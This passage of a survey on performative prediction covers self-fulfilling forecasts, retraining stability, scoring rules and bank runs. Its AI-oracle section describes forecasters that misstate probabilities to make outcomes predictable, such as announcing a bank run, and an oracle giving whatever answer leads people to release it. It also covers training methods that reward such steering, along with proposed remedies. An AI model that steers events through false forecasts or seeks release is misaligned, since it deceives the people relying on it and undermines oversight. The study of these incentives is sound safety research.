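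Suppose the lender in the table has settled at a forecast of 40% and considers switching to 0%. On its existing loans, a forecast of 0% has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast, so judged by learning alone, the switch makes the forecast much worse. But cheaper loans then lower the default rate to 20%, and this steering reduces the error by 0.20. The final error is 0.20, which is lower than the original 0.24 only because of steering.

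No one analyzing only the existing loans would have recommended the switch. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in general terms why optimality is hard to certify. A model and its own data are enough to check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on data that nobody has collected. A forecaster who knew D(θ) well enough to simulate it could run the comparison on a computer, but any other forecaster would have to experiment on real people.

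If the lender knows ε, it can rule out some of those experiments with a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. A forecast of 100% would have an error of 0.60 on the loans made under the 40% forecast. The shift in the data could reduce this by at most 0.30, so the error cannot be lower than 0.30. That is worse than the current 0.24, so the lender can reject the forecast without trying it. The same calculation for a forecast of 0% gives a lower bound of 0.20. Since this is below 0.24, the lender would have to try the forecast to find out whether it is better.

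In this example steering also helps the borrowers, but only by luck, because announcing 100% sometimes lowers the error just as much. A lender that cares about defaults should include them in the loss function instead of relying on accuracy to reduce them. Perdomo notes that the framework allows this.

The 0% forecast also works only while it keeps its influence. The lender's pricing rule will continue to use it, but people who read a public forecast of 0% and then saw the event happen one time in five would stop believing the forecaster, and R would change.

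### Performative power

How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this its performative power and define it as

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would have been if the firm had taken action f, and dist is any suitable measure of the difference. The lender at 40% could raise its forecast to 100%, which would increase defaults by 30 points, or lower it to 0%, which would reduce them by 20. The larger change, 30 points, is its power over defaults, assuming that no borrower reacts in the opposite direction to the rest. The measure depends on which actions the investigator counts as possible. If a regulator allowed the lender to change its forecast by only 10 points, its power would be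 5 points.

Under suitable smoothness conditions, steering can reduce a model's error by at most a constant times P, the firm's performative power. A firm with no performative power can reduce its error only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a firm too small to affect the market price.

The best measurements come from search engines rather than forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results in a randomised experiment and found that consistently moving down the top result could divert as much as 66% of its traffic. The survey then estimates how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. It assumes that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and that the effect on all of that traffic is a fifth smaller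 than 66%. Multiplying these together gives about 30%. Only the 66% comes from the experiment, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed figures.

Competition usually reduces performative power. Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones. In a simple model that the survey describes, if two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any performative power. The effect is milder in the loan example. Suppose the lender sets its interest rate by the average forecast of two credit bureaus, so that R = 0.2 + 0.25p₁ + 0.25p₂, and each bureau picks the forecast that minimises its own error given the other's. Both then announce 30%, and 35% of borrowers default. A single bureau with all the influence would announce 0%. Ten bureaus would announce about 39%, close to the stable forecast, because each has too little influence to gain much by steering. This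 assumes that the bureaus act separately. If they all bought their forecasts from the same AI company, that company would have the full influence of a monopoly.

### Jumps, outside events and rival forecasters

The 2020 framework assumes that people respond to each model regardless of the models that came before it, that only one organisation's model affects the data, and that the response is smooth, with a known ε. Researchers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 removing these assumptions.

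Smoothness is the least realistic assumption. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because outcomes jump wherever people act on a fixed cut-off, as the school counsellors did. When the influence is smooth but strong (εβ/γ clearly above 1), a stable model exists but finding one is PPAD-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general method.

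Farina and Perdomo avoided both problems in an earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). They use no-regret algorithms, whose average error over time is almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the forecaster picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is performatively stable, meaning that no fixed model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. This holds for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

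One such algorithm is retraining on the whole history instead of the latest data. In the epidemic example, where officials act only on forecasts above 50%, retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%. Averaging all past outcomes gives 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57%, with ever smaller swings. But the forecasts still miss by about 50 points each time, so they become more stable without becoming informative. The same change works much better for the police force. Starting from 45%, its forecasts become 56%, 49.4% and 49.8%, then settle on the correct 50%.

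Deploying a new model is often the most demanding step, and even a large platform may do it only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo's later method needs far fewer deployments than the earlier one. Cutting the permitted error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number of deployments, compared with an increase of a hundredfold or more under the earlier method. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives one stable model, so there is no need to pick among them at random.

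Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that equal a fixed signal plus β times the forecast, as in the loan example. (His β is the slope of the response, not the constant in the theorem.) Without a penalty, retraining settles only if β is between −1 and 1. He shows that penalizing large forecasts can make it settle even when feedback is very strong, but the penalty also biases the forecasts. With a penalty weight of 1, the police force's forecast would settle at 34%, exactly half of the true risk at that forecast.

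Hardt also shows how to avoid most of the retraining. The lender's first three forecasts were 20%, 30% and 35%. The second change was half the first, so β is 0.5. The signal is 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20 points, and the stable forecast is 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40%. Two rounds of retraining are enough to find it. The same calculation gives 50% for the police force, whose retraining never settles. The calculation works because these examples have no noise and the response stays the same. If β or the signal changes from year to year, neither can be worked out from the ratio of successive changes.

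In practice, both change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the response to the model with outside events that the model cannot affect. If outside events account for a share α of the data, the condition for retraining to converge loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). With α at a quarter, the police force's effective slope changes from −1.2 to −0.9, and the swings die out. But the stable forecast now moves whenever the outside events do, and the farther it moves, the larger the forecaster's total extra error.

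Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can remove the guarantee that the model converges. The paper's remedy uses a range of possible outcomes for the rejected applicants, which keeps the model within a limited distance of the true stable one.

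Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that depend on every model used so far, and to several forecasters who influence the same outcome. With several forecasters, stability means that no single fixed model would have given any of them a noticeably lower average error on the data their models jointly produced. This suits navigation apps that share roads, and would suit competing AI forecasters. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds statistical methods for measuring how uncertain the estimated models are, with one forecaster or several.

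### Whether the theory fits economic forecasts

All of this theory grew out of predictions about individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in macroeconomics one central forecast moves the whole economy, while a lender's model affects people through thousands of separate predictions. The machine learning theory also allows for models too simple to predict everyone correctly, so a stable model may only be the best of a poor set. The economists of 1954, by contrast, assumed that a perfect private forecast was available.

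The definitions apply easily to a central bank that publishes a probability of recession every quarter. The forecast is one public number with a response function, so the bank can ask whether the forecast is stable, whether a different one would have a lower error, and how much of any improvement would come from steering.

The results about retraining apply poorly to the central bank. A lender with 10,000 loans a year knows its default rate to within about one percentage point. The central bank sees one outcome per forecast, and if it retrained on the latest outcome alone, it would have to announce a probability of either 0% or 100%. Forty years of quarterly forecasts would give it only 160 outcomes, and the economy's response to forecasts would surely have changed over that period. People's memories also matter more than they do in lending. Firms that cancelled investment plans after last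 quarter's warning cannot cancel them again, so the same forecast has a different effect the second time.

A subtler problem is that people in an economy react to each other. The theorem that links the search experiment to performative power assumes that one user's clicks do not affect another's, which is reasonable for search results but not for shoppers who can see the shelves emptying. Suppose a shopper's chance of hoarding rises by 0.3 points for each one-point increase in the forecast, and by 0.8 points for each one-point increase in the share of other shoppers who hoard. An experiment that showed the forecast to a few isolated shoppers would measure a slope of 0.3, well within the range where retraining settles. If everybody saw the forecast, the slope would be 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5, which is outside that range.

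## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has reason to say

If a client pays a forecaster by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, an honest forecast is certain to earn the most on average only if it does not affect the event. If it does affect the event, the forecast that earns the most is usually one the forecaster knows to be false. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that a very capable forecasting system might push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. The mathematics behind this worry is sound, but whether it applies to a particular AI system depends on how its developers train it, how many people act on its forecasts, and whether the system can anticipate their reactions.

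### Why honesty stops paying

A public forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)),

where the first term is the forecast's error and the second is the event's unpredictability, which a forecaster can reduce by steering.

At a fixed point the error is zero, and a small misstatement hardly raises it, because the square of a small number is tiny. The same misstatement usually changes the unpredictability by much more. The slope of the whole score at a fixed point is R′(p) × (1 − 2p), where R′(p) is the slope of the response function. The score's slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or if p is exactly 50%. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, the forecaster can improve its expected score by reporting a slightly different probability from the true one.

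Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is the normal case under any smooth proper scoring rule. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a reasonably varied family, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and best-scoring.

Suppose R(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, so that 30% is the correct forecast. The forecaster scores best by announcing 23.3%, which lowers the true chance to 28.7%. That announcement misstates the risk by more than five percentage points, yet improves the expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207. A forecaster who already knew R could calculate the best announcement, but one who compared the two by trial and error would need about 50,000 outcomes of each before the difference clearly stood out from chance.

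Self-defeating forecasts create the opposite incentive. Suppose that when a traffic service announces a jam risk of p, the true risk becomes R(p) = 0.70 − 0.75p. A forecast of 40% would match the true risk, but the service scores slightly better by announcing 43%, because the higher forecast lowers the true risk to about 38%.

### The best announcement for a bank run

The stakes are higher for the newspaper whose readers decide whether to take their money out of a bank. Its forecast is correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues use a quadratic score, S = 2**p**·**q** − |**p**|², where **p** lists the forecast probabilities of a run and of no run, and **q** lists the true ones. For two outcomes, S equals 1 minus twice the Brier score, so it ranks forecasts in the same order, but higher is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster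 gave to whatever happened. Working both out for the bank gives:

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 | minus infinity |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.314 |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.841 | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |
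| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic score, the best reassuring announcement is about a 3.1% chance of a run, but the newspaper scores higher by announcing that a run is certain. The bank then has a 94.6% chance of a run. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so the newspaper has reason not to announce 100%, but it still scores best by announcing about 97%.

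Announcing 100% wins under both scores because it leaves a 5.4% chance of a surprise, compared with 8.1% for announcing 0%. Neither score rewards a bank run in itself. If depositors trusted reassurance a little more, so that a forecast of 0% cut the risk of a run below 5.4%, announcing 0% would win instead. A newspaper would need to know its readers' reactions this precisely to tell whether its scoring rule rewarded saving the bank or destroying it.

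### How large the misstatement can be

If a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the dishonesty is limited. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most the slope of R at that forecast times the forecast's distance from 50%. Since that distance is never more than 50 points, the error is at most half the slope. If each one-point change in the published forecast changes the true chance by 0.2 points, the error is at most 10 points. For the logarithmic score, Oesterheld and colleagues found numerically that the limit is about 4.5 points.

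In their simulations, errors of more than 5 or 10 points are common. For events with two outcomes and a straight-line response, the worst cases reach the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. For events with five outcomes, they drew random linear response functions and solved 948 of them. The average misstatement was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and in a quarter of the cases it was nearly 10 points or more. Nobody estimated these response functions from real depositors or voters, so the simulations do not establish how large the errors would be in practice.

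When there are two possible outcomes, a client can make the errors as small as it likes by changing the scoring rule. Suppose the expected reward for an honest forecast of p grows as e^(Kp), for some K the client chooses. The announcement that maximizes expected reward then misses the true chance by the slope of R divided by K, where R gives the true chance that results from each announcement. If the slope is 0.5, keeping the error to one percentage point requires a K of 50. But the same small misstatement then reduces the forecaster's expected reward about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that can guarantee such small errors has this kind of imbalance. They doubt that anyone would pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half, and an AI system trained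 on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the rule penalized errors only slightly.

An exponential rule also scores some correct forecasts higher than others. A version that gives higher scores to higher probabilities favours 90% for the bank, while one that gives higher scores to lower probabilities favours 10%. A client could therefore protect the bank by choosing the right version, but would have to decide in advance, for every question, which outcome is better.

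With three or more outcomes, such as no run, a run on one bank and a general panic, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of three outcomes can move in more than one direction, and under any rule, a misstatement in some directions lowers the expected score by almost nothing. With some response functions, exactly those misstatements make the outcome more predictable, which raises the forecaster's score. The proof shows that a small error, roughly 0.013 times the slope, is unavoidable when influence is weak, though the true minimum may be higher. This rules out perfect honesty but is little cause for alarm when the forecaster has little influence.

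### The argument about oracles

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Researchers hope this limit will keep it from doing much harm while leaving it useful. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) objects that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward would then give that answer, whether or not it was true.

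*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats the most extreme form of the worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The bank-run scores suggest a less dramatic version, in which an oracle that aims only for a good score causes a bank run to get one.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's staff disagree about how its prediction machine will behave. An intern worries that the machine will have to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations and does not plan for reward. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that their rivals did not expect. Demski was unsure what such a machine would do, and did not mean any of the characters to be entirely right.

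The arithmetic shows which announcement would earn the most reward. To conclude that a real system will make that announcement, we also have to assume that training rewards the system for the effects of its forecasts, that those effects are large enough to matter, and that the system can predict them or find them by chance.

### What training rewards

Developers can train a forecaster on questions whose answers were settled before training began. Its forecasts cannot change those answers, so it gets no reward for trying to influence them. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that a system trained this way may never learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts. The same applies to reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded actions more frequent, provided the rewarded forecasts are about settled questions.

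Training on the outcomes of published forecasts is riskier, and the risk depends on the method. Suppose the newspaper's system has been announcing 90%. One method, called stop-gradient, treats the outcome as given when it works out how to change the forecast. It moves the forecast towards what happened, up a little after a run and down by more after a quiet month. At 90% there are nine runs for every quiet month, so the corrections balance and the forecast stays at 90%.

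Reinforcement learning with policy gradients instead tries slightly different forecasts and makes the better-scoring ones more common. An announcement of 92% has an expected Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.101 for 88%, because it makes a run more likely and so easier to predict. The forecast therefore creeps up towards 100%. In an idealised version with many identical banks and small adjustments, the two methods end up here:

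| Training method | Starting forecast | Final forecast | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct towards outcomes | below 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct towards outcomes | above 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Reinforce high scores | below 52% | 3% | 8% |
| Reinforce high scores | above 52% | 100% | 95% |

A system that learns in small steps from a forecast of 10% would therefore settle on one that slightly understates the risk. It would never discover that predicting a run with certainty scores better, because every forecast from just above 3% to about 92% scores worse than the one it settled on. To find that out, it would have to try very different forecasts or reason about the depositors. Even if it experimented, it would need to test each of the two announcements on about 800 banks before the advantage of predicting a run clearly stood out from chance.

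Training that corrects forecasts towards outcomes is the better choice because, if it settles, it settles at a correct forecast, and it does not favour the most predictable one. But it is only a partial remedy, because the newspaper can still settle at 90%, and a run would harm the bank's depositors even if nobody had optimised for it.

Developers can also reward steering without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best forecast of each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Population-based training runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When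 the population was large, it often produced programs that did exploit the effect. Copies that had recently given up some accuracy had easier targets when the worst were replaced, so they survived.

Ordinary methods are not always safe either. In a second test, a program repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It was meant to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. But in three of five runs, a standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even without selection among copies. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so it credited the current move with a reward that the earlier move had produced. A forecaster that publishes similar forecasts week after week could likewise credit its current forecast with the effects of earlier ones.

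Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and quicker to change its users. Among equally accurate programs, this training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a weak forecaster may pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail. The researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the result applies to training methods and is weak evidence about real news feeds.

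One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the programs among copies of the environment so that each program's investment benefits another. It worked well in the simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten programs. It failed in the recommender simulation. It would also be hard to apply to bank runs, because there is only one economy and so no copies to rotate forecasters among.

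Companies and customers also select forecasters. A firm that keeps its highest-scoring model each quarter and retires the rest is running a slow version of population-based training. This is harmless if the models are scored on outcomes they cannot influence, which is probably true of most tournament questions. It becomes a problem if the firm picks models by their record on widely read forecasts of runs and shortages.

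Hudson lists other ways a model could come to steer. It may search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or it may learn only from history and then behave differently once it has information that people are reading its forecasts. Either can happen even if the model is trained on settled questions. There is little evidence about which methods developers used for the leading language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026, and we cannot determine from the theory alone whether any of them has learned to steer.

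### Whether one forecaster has enough influence

The newspaper in the example has all the influence because its readers consult nobody else. Ten equally trusted forecasters, like the credit bureaus, would each have little to gain by steering the outcome. If they shared a total slope of 0.5, their best announcements under the Brier score would miss the true chance by at most 2.5 points. Treutlein and Hudson similarly conclude that a simple prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts settles close to a fixed point when every trader has a small weight.

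This is a good reason to doubt that a typical AI forecaster gains much from steering today. It is a weaker reason when most investors rely on a single forecaster or a single underlying model. Although competition removes most of the reward for lying, a market of small traders can also settle at 90% instead of the harmless forecast.

### Whether the system understands its own influence

A system that plans to steer events with its forecasts needs a model of what happens after it publishes them. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum writer John_Maxwell (2019) guessed that a prediction machine would treat itself like any other object. He compared it to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but has to learn how brains work by observation. The machine's model of the world might include a famous forecaster without using the fact that the machine is that forecaster.

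In the comments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed. He argued that training favours simple models, so a model that has to describe its own behaviour would reuse its prediction machinery to do so rather than store a second copy. Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on the training data. If a model's forecasts affect the outcomes it trains on, training will tend to favour models that find self-consistent forecasts. A model probably will not look for them if developers train it only on data it cannot affect and then freeze it.

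Finnveden's answer seems the most useful because a developer can act on it. Hubinger may be right that self-knowledge is easy to acquire, but a system can have that knowledge without having any reason to exploit its influence. The exchange also concerned hypothetical systems, whereas a current language model's training data can include descriptions of AI forecasters, and its web searches can return its own published forecasts. Ignorance of its own existence is therefore a weak safeguard.

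A machine can make self-fulfilling forecasts without any knowledge of itself. In the same discussion, Demski imagined a person who often asks a machine what he will do next and tends to follow the answer. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and the two drift towards a fixed point without anyone intending it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell's follow-up, adds that two machines with no knowledge of themselves could also reach a fixed point if each reads the other's forecasts. So could a machine that assumes some other forecaster is always right and revises its story about the future until that forecaster's prediction comes true within it. None of this makes the machine favour the most predictable outcome, but it could still leave the bank at 90%.

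### Audits and flat fees

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a client who can investigate the forecaster and fine it for misreporting. In the example where 30% is correct and the slope is 0.2, the forecaster announces 23.3% without a fine. If the expected fine is five times the square of the misstatement, it announces 29.3%. A larger fine brings the forecast closer to 30% but never all the way, because the fine for a small enough misstatement is less than the resulting gain in the accuracy payment.

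Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed fee, minus the fine, instead of paying for accuracy. The forecaster then does best by telling the truth. Many organisations have a similar arrangement with professional economists, who draw a salary and lose their reputations if they are caught inventing figures.

An audit works only if the auditor can recognise a misstatement. In Chan's model, the chance of failing an audit depends on the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which the auditor would have to know at least roughly. Emails may reveal that a human analyst privately believed the probability was 30%. It is less clear what the equivalent evidence would be for an AI system or, as Chan notes, how to penalise it. A developer could apply a penalty during training, but calculating it would require knowing the probability that the client wanted from the forecaster.

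### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's remedy applies to conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome for each action a decision-maker might take. These remove the forecast's influence through the choice of action, but they create a new reason to lie. Suppose a central bank will adopt whichever of two rescue plans has the better forecast. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving a commercial bank and plan B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If it claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the central bank adopts plan B, whose failure is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56. (The probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this with a single forecaster.)

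Hudson adds a second forecaster and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the central bank believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely claims 20% for plan A while the other honestly says 50%, the central bank still adopts plan A, and the liar expects to lose by 0.22. Neither can gain by making the central bank choose a more predictable plan, since that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about that action. In a toy experiment, training with this reward also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than only removing the incentive to manipulate.

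The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a rescue plan that nobody has tried. The forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about plans that the central bank rejects. And the central bank has to commit to believing the optimist when forecasters disagree, although with exactly two forecasters it can often use the average instead.

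Rewarding relative accuracy can also help with ordinary public forecasts, but less reliably. Suppose two newspapers forecast the bank run, readers respond to the average, and each paper's reward is its quadratic score minus its rival's. A paper then wins if the true chance is closer to its own forecast than to its rival's. If both announce 10%, neither can gain by changing. If both announce 90%, one can win by switching to 0%, which lowers the average to 45% and the true chance to 41%. Competition therefore favours the harmless forecast, but only because the tipping point is as high as 60%. If it were 40%, a paper could win by switching from 10% to 100%, which would push the average past the tipping point and help cause the run.

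### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose removing the reward for influence. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but a random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The oracle gets no reward for published answers, so it does best by giving b, the event's probability with no published forecast.

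For the newspaper's bank, b is 10%, and publishing 10% is accurate and harmless. In the epidemic example, where officials act only on forecasts above 50%, the oracle would report a 100% chance of an outbreak. The officials would then prevent it, so the forecast would look completely wrong, but most people want warnings to work this way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also argues that predictions about future risks should be self-negating. It proposes a variant that hides the forecast only inside the system's planning model. No real warning has to be hidden, but the forecast then depends on how well the system can predict what would happen without it.

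Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the basic design on 26 invented companies. When the system's profit forecast became public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The system's error fell to zero only on forecasts that stayed hidden. For a company that would have earned 6, the system learned to forecast 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The forecast of 6 was exactly right about what the company would have earned without publication, but too low for investors who wanted to know what it would actually earn.

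Hiding forecasts has drawbacks. If a newspaper withholds one in twenty at random, a thousand bank forecasts produce only about fifty scored outcomes, and some of the withheld warnings might have saved a bank. Readers may also react to the missing forecast. The automated judge must be able to measure the outcome, so a forecast about a medical treatment is useless for training unless somebody still gives the treatment after the forecast is withheld.

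The design also fails if people can get the answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after the mechanism has hidden the first one's answer. If the first oracle anticipates this, its forecast will include the public's reaction to the second one's answer. That rule is easy to follow with one experimental system in a laboratory, but a newspaper that hides its AI forecast of a bank run cannot stop its readers from asking another AI system the same question.

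## Bank runs and other rushes to sell

In the newspaper example, when the forecast chance of a bank run was in the middle of the range, each extra percentage point published raised the true chance by more than a point. The formula was only an illustration, but depositors have a good reason to react like that. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that joining a run can be each depositor's best choice, even at a bank that could have repaid everybody without a run.

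### One bank, two outcomes

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a small bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000. After a year the loans will repay $10,000, but if the bank has to sell them early, it gets only 75 cents for each dollar it lent. Depositors can withdraw their $100 at any time, and those who wait a year share whatever is left. Twenty depositors need their money early for reasons unrelated to the bank.

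| Depositors who withdraw early | Paid to each who withdraws | Paid to each who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 | $125 |
| 40 | $100 | $111 |
| 50 | $100 | $100 |
| 60 | $100 | $83 |
| 80 | $100 | nothing |
| 100 | $80 on average | (nobody waits) |

If only those 20 withdraw, the cash covers them and everybody else gets $125, so waiting is better. If everybody withdraws, the bank raises $8,000, which pays the first 80 people in the queue and leaves nothing for the last 20. Anyone who waited would also get nothing, so joining the queue is better. With these numbers, waiting is better than withdrawing if fewer than 50 people withdraw, and worse if more than 50 do. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that each person gains more from an action the more others take it.

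Merton's depositors believed a false rumour about their bank, but depositors who know the bank's accounts perfectly can also run if they fear that others will withdraw. Deposit insurance removes that fear. If the government guarantees everybody's $100, waiting never pays less than withdrawing, so nobody has a reason to start a run.

The theory does not predict whether a run will happen. Anything that everybody notices could determine this, even an event unrelated to the bank, which economists call a sunspot. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that bank supervisors cannot measure a sunspot or test a bank against one. A widely read forecast of a run could have the same effect, and it would at least be easy to observe.

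### A threshold for panic

Later economists found that a little private uncertainty can make the outcome predictable. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this idea, known as global games, to currency attacks, and in 2005 Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied it to bank runs.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, use a simple version to test AI investors. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them can redeem their shares now for 1 each, and the other 20 always stay. An investor who stays receives

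2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where W is the number who redeem and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. The factor of 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1.

If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. If θ is above 0.77, staying is best even if everyone else redeems. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do. When θ is 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems and 0.79 if the other 29 do.

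Now suppose that each investor has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. An investor whose estimate is 0.51 knows that θ could be below 0.5 and that people with lower estimates will redeem in any case, so she redeems too. Her decision gives an investor with an estimate of 0.52 a reason to redeem, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning in favour of staying works downwards from 0.77, and the two chains meet at a single threshold.

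An investor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold has no idea whether it is high or low compared with the others', so to her every number of other people redeeming, from 0 to 29, is equally likely. The fraction in the formula then averages 0.874. Staying therefore pays 2θ × 0.874, which equals 1 when θ is 0.572, so the threshold is 0.572. If θ is between 0.5 and 0.572, the run is a panic, because most investors redeem although they would all have earned more by staying.

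A forecaster who knew how θ varies could work out the probability of a panic, which the 1983 theory did not allow. But that probability depends on who knows what and how accurately. Rajan and Ruaño point out that this is very hard to establish for a real bank, especially when people learn about the run from each other as it happens.

### Why a public forecast carries extra weight

Suppose an investor has two equally reliable estimates of the fund's θ, 0.52 from a published forecast and 0.62 from her own research. Her best estimate is their average, 0.57.

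She also needs to guess what the others think. They have all read the same forecast of 0.52, and she expects their private research to be right on average, which to her means 0.57. So she expects their average estimate to be 0.545. If she goes a step further and guesses what they expect each other to think, she gets 0.5325. The forecast has a weight of one half in her own estimate, three quarters in her guess about their estimates, and seven eighths in the next step. Her research counts for less each time because nobody else has seen it.

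So when an investor's return depends on what others do, it is rational to give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. (The same problem has led to a long debate about how much central banks should publish.)

A very good public forecast could also remove the threshold. If everybody trusts it so much that private research adds nothing, they all have the same information, and both outcomes become possible again between 0.5 and 0.77. A forecast of the run itself, such as "There is a 60% chance of a run", is directly about what other investors will do, so it can also help decide which outcome happens, even if it contains no news about the fund's investments.

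### Silicon Valley Bank

At the end of 2022, about 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) were uninsured, because its customers, many of them technology start-ups, kept far more than the $250,000 insured limit in their accounts. Rising interest rates had also reduced the market value of its long-term assets. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's $173.1 billion in deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

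Rajan and Ruaño, who collect these figures from official reviews, estimate what would have happened if every depositor had withdrawn. SVB had $13.0 billion in liquid assets and $174.0 billion in illiquid ones. If it had sold the illiquid assets at 85 cents on the dollar, it could have repaid about 93 cents of each dollar deposited, although at face value its assets were worth more than its deposits. On these numbers, SVB looks like the small bank above, where both outcomes are possible. But the 15% discount is an assumption, and SVB's losses from higher interest rates were real, so its depositors had reason to worry about those losses as well as about other depositors withdrawing.

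The trouble spread quickly. Researchers studying payments data found that 22 banks suffered outflows resembling a run. A few large depositors withdrew most of the money, and the banks they left tended to have weak balance sheets. First Republic, where 68% of deposits were uninsured, was among the hardest hit. Other banks deposited $30 billion there to steady it, but it failed on 1 May.

The main evidence on social media comes from the economist Anthony Cookson and four co-authors, who concluded that Twitter activity fuelled the run on SVB and that other regional banks more exposed to such talk suffered more distress. Rajan and Ruaño analysed the same tweets and found that a small fraction of accounts produced most of the retweets, and that discussion of First Republic rose soon after discussion of SVB.

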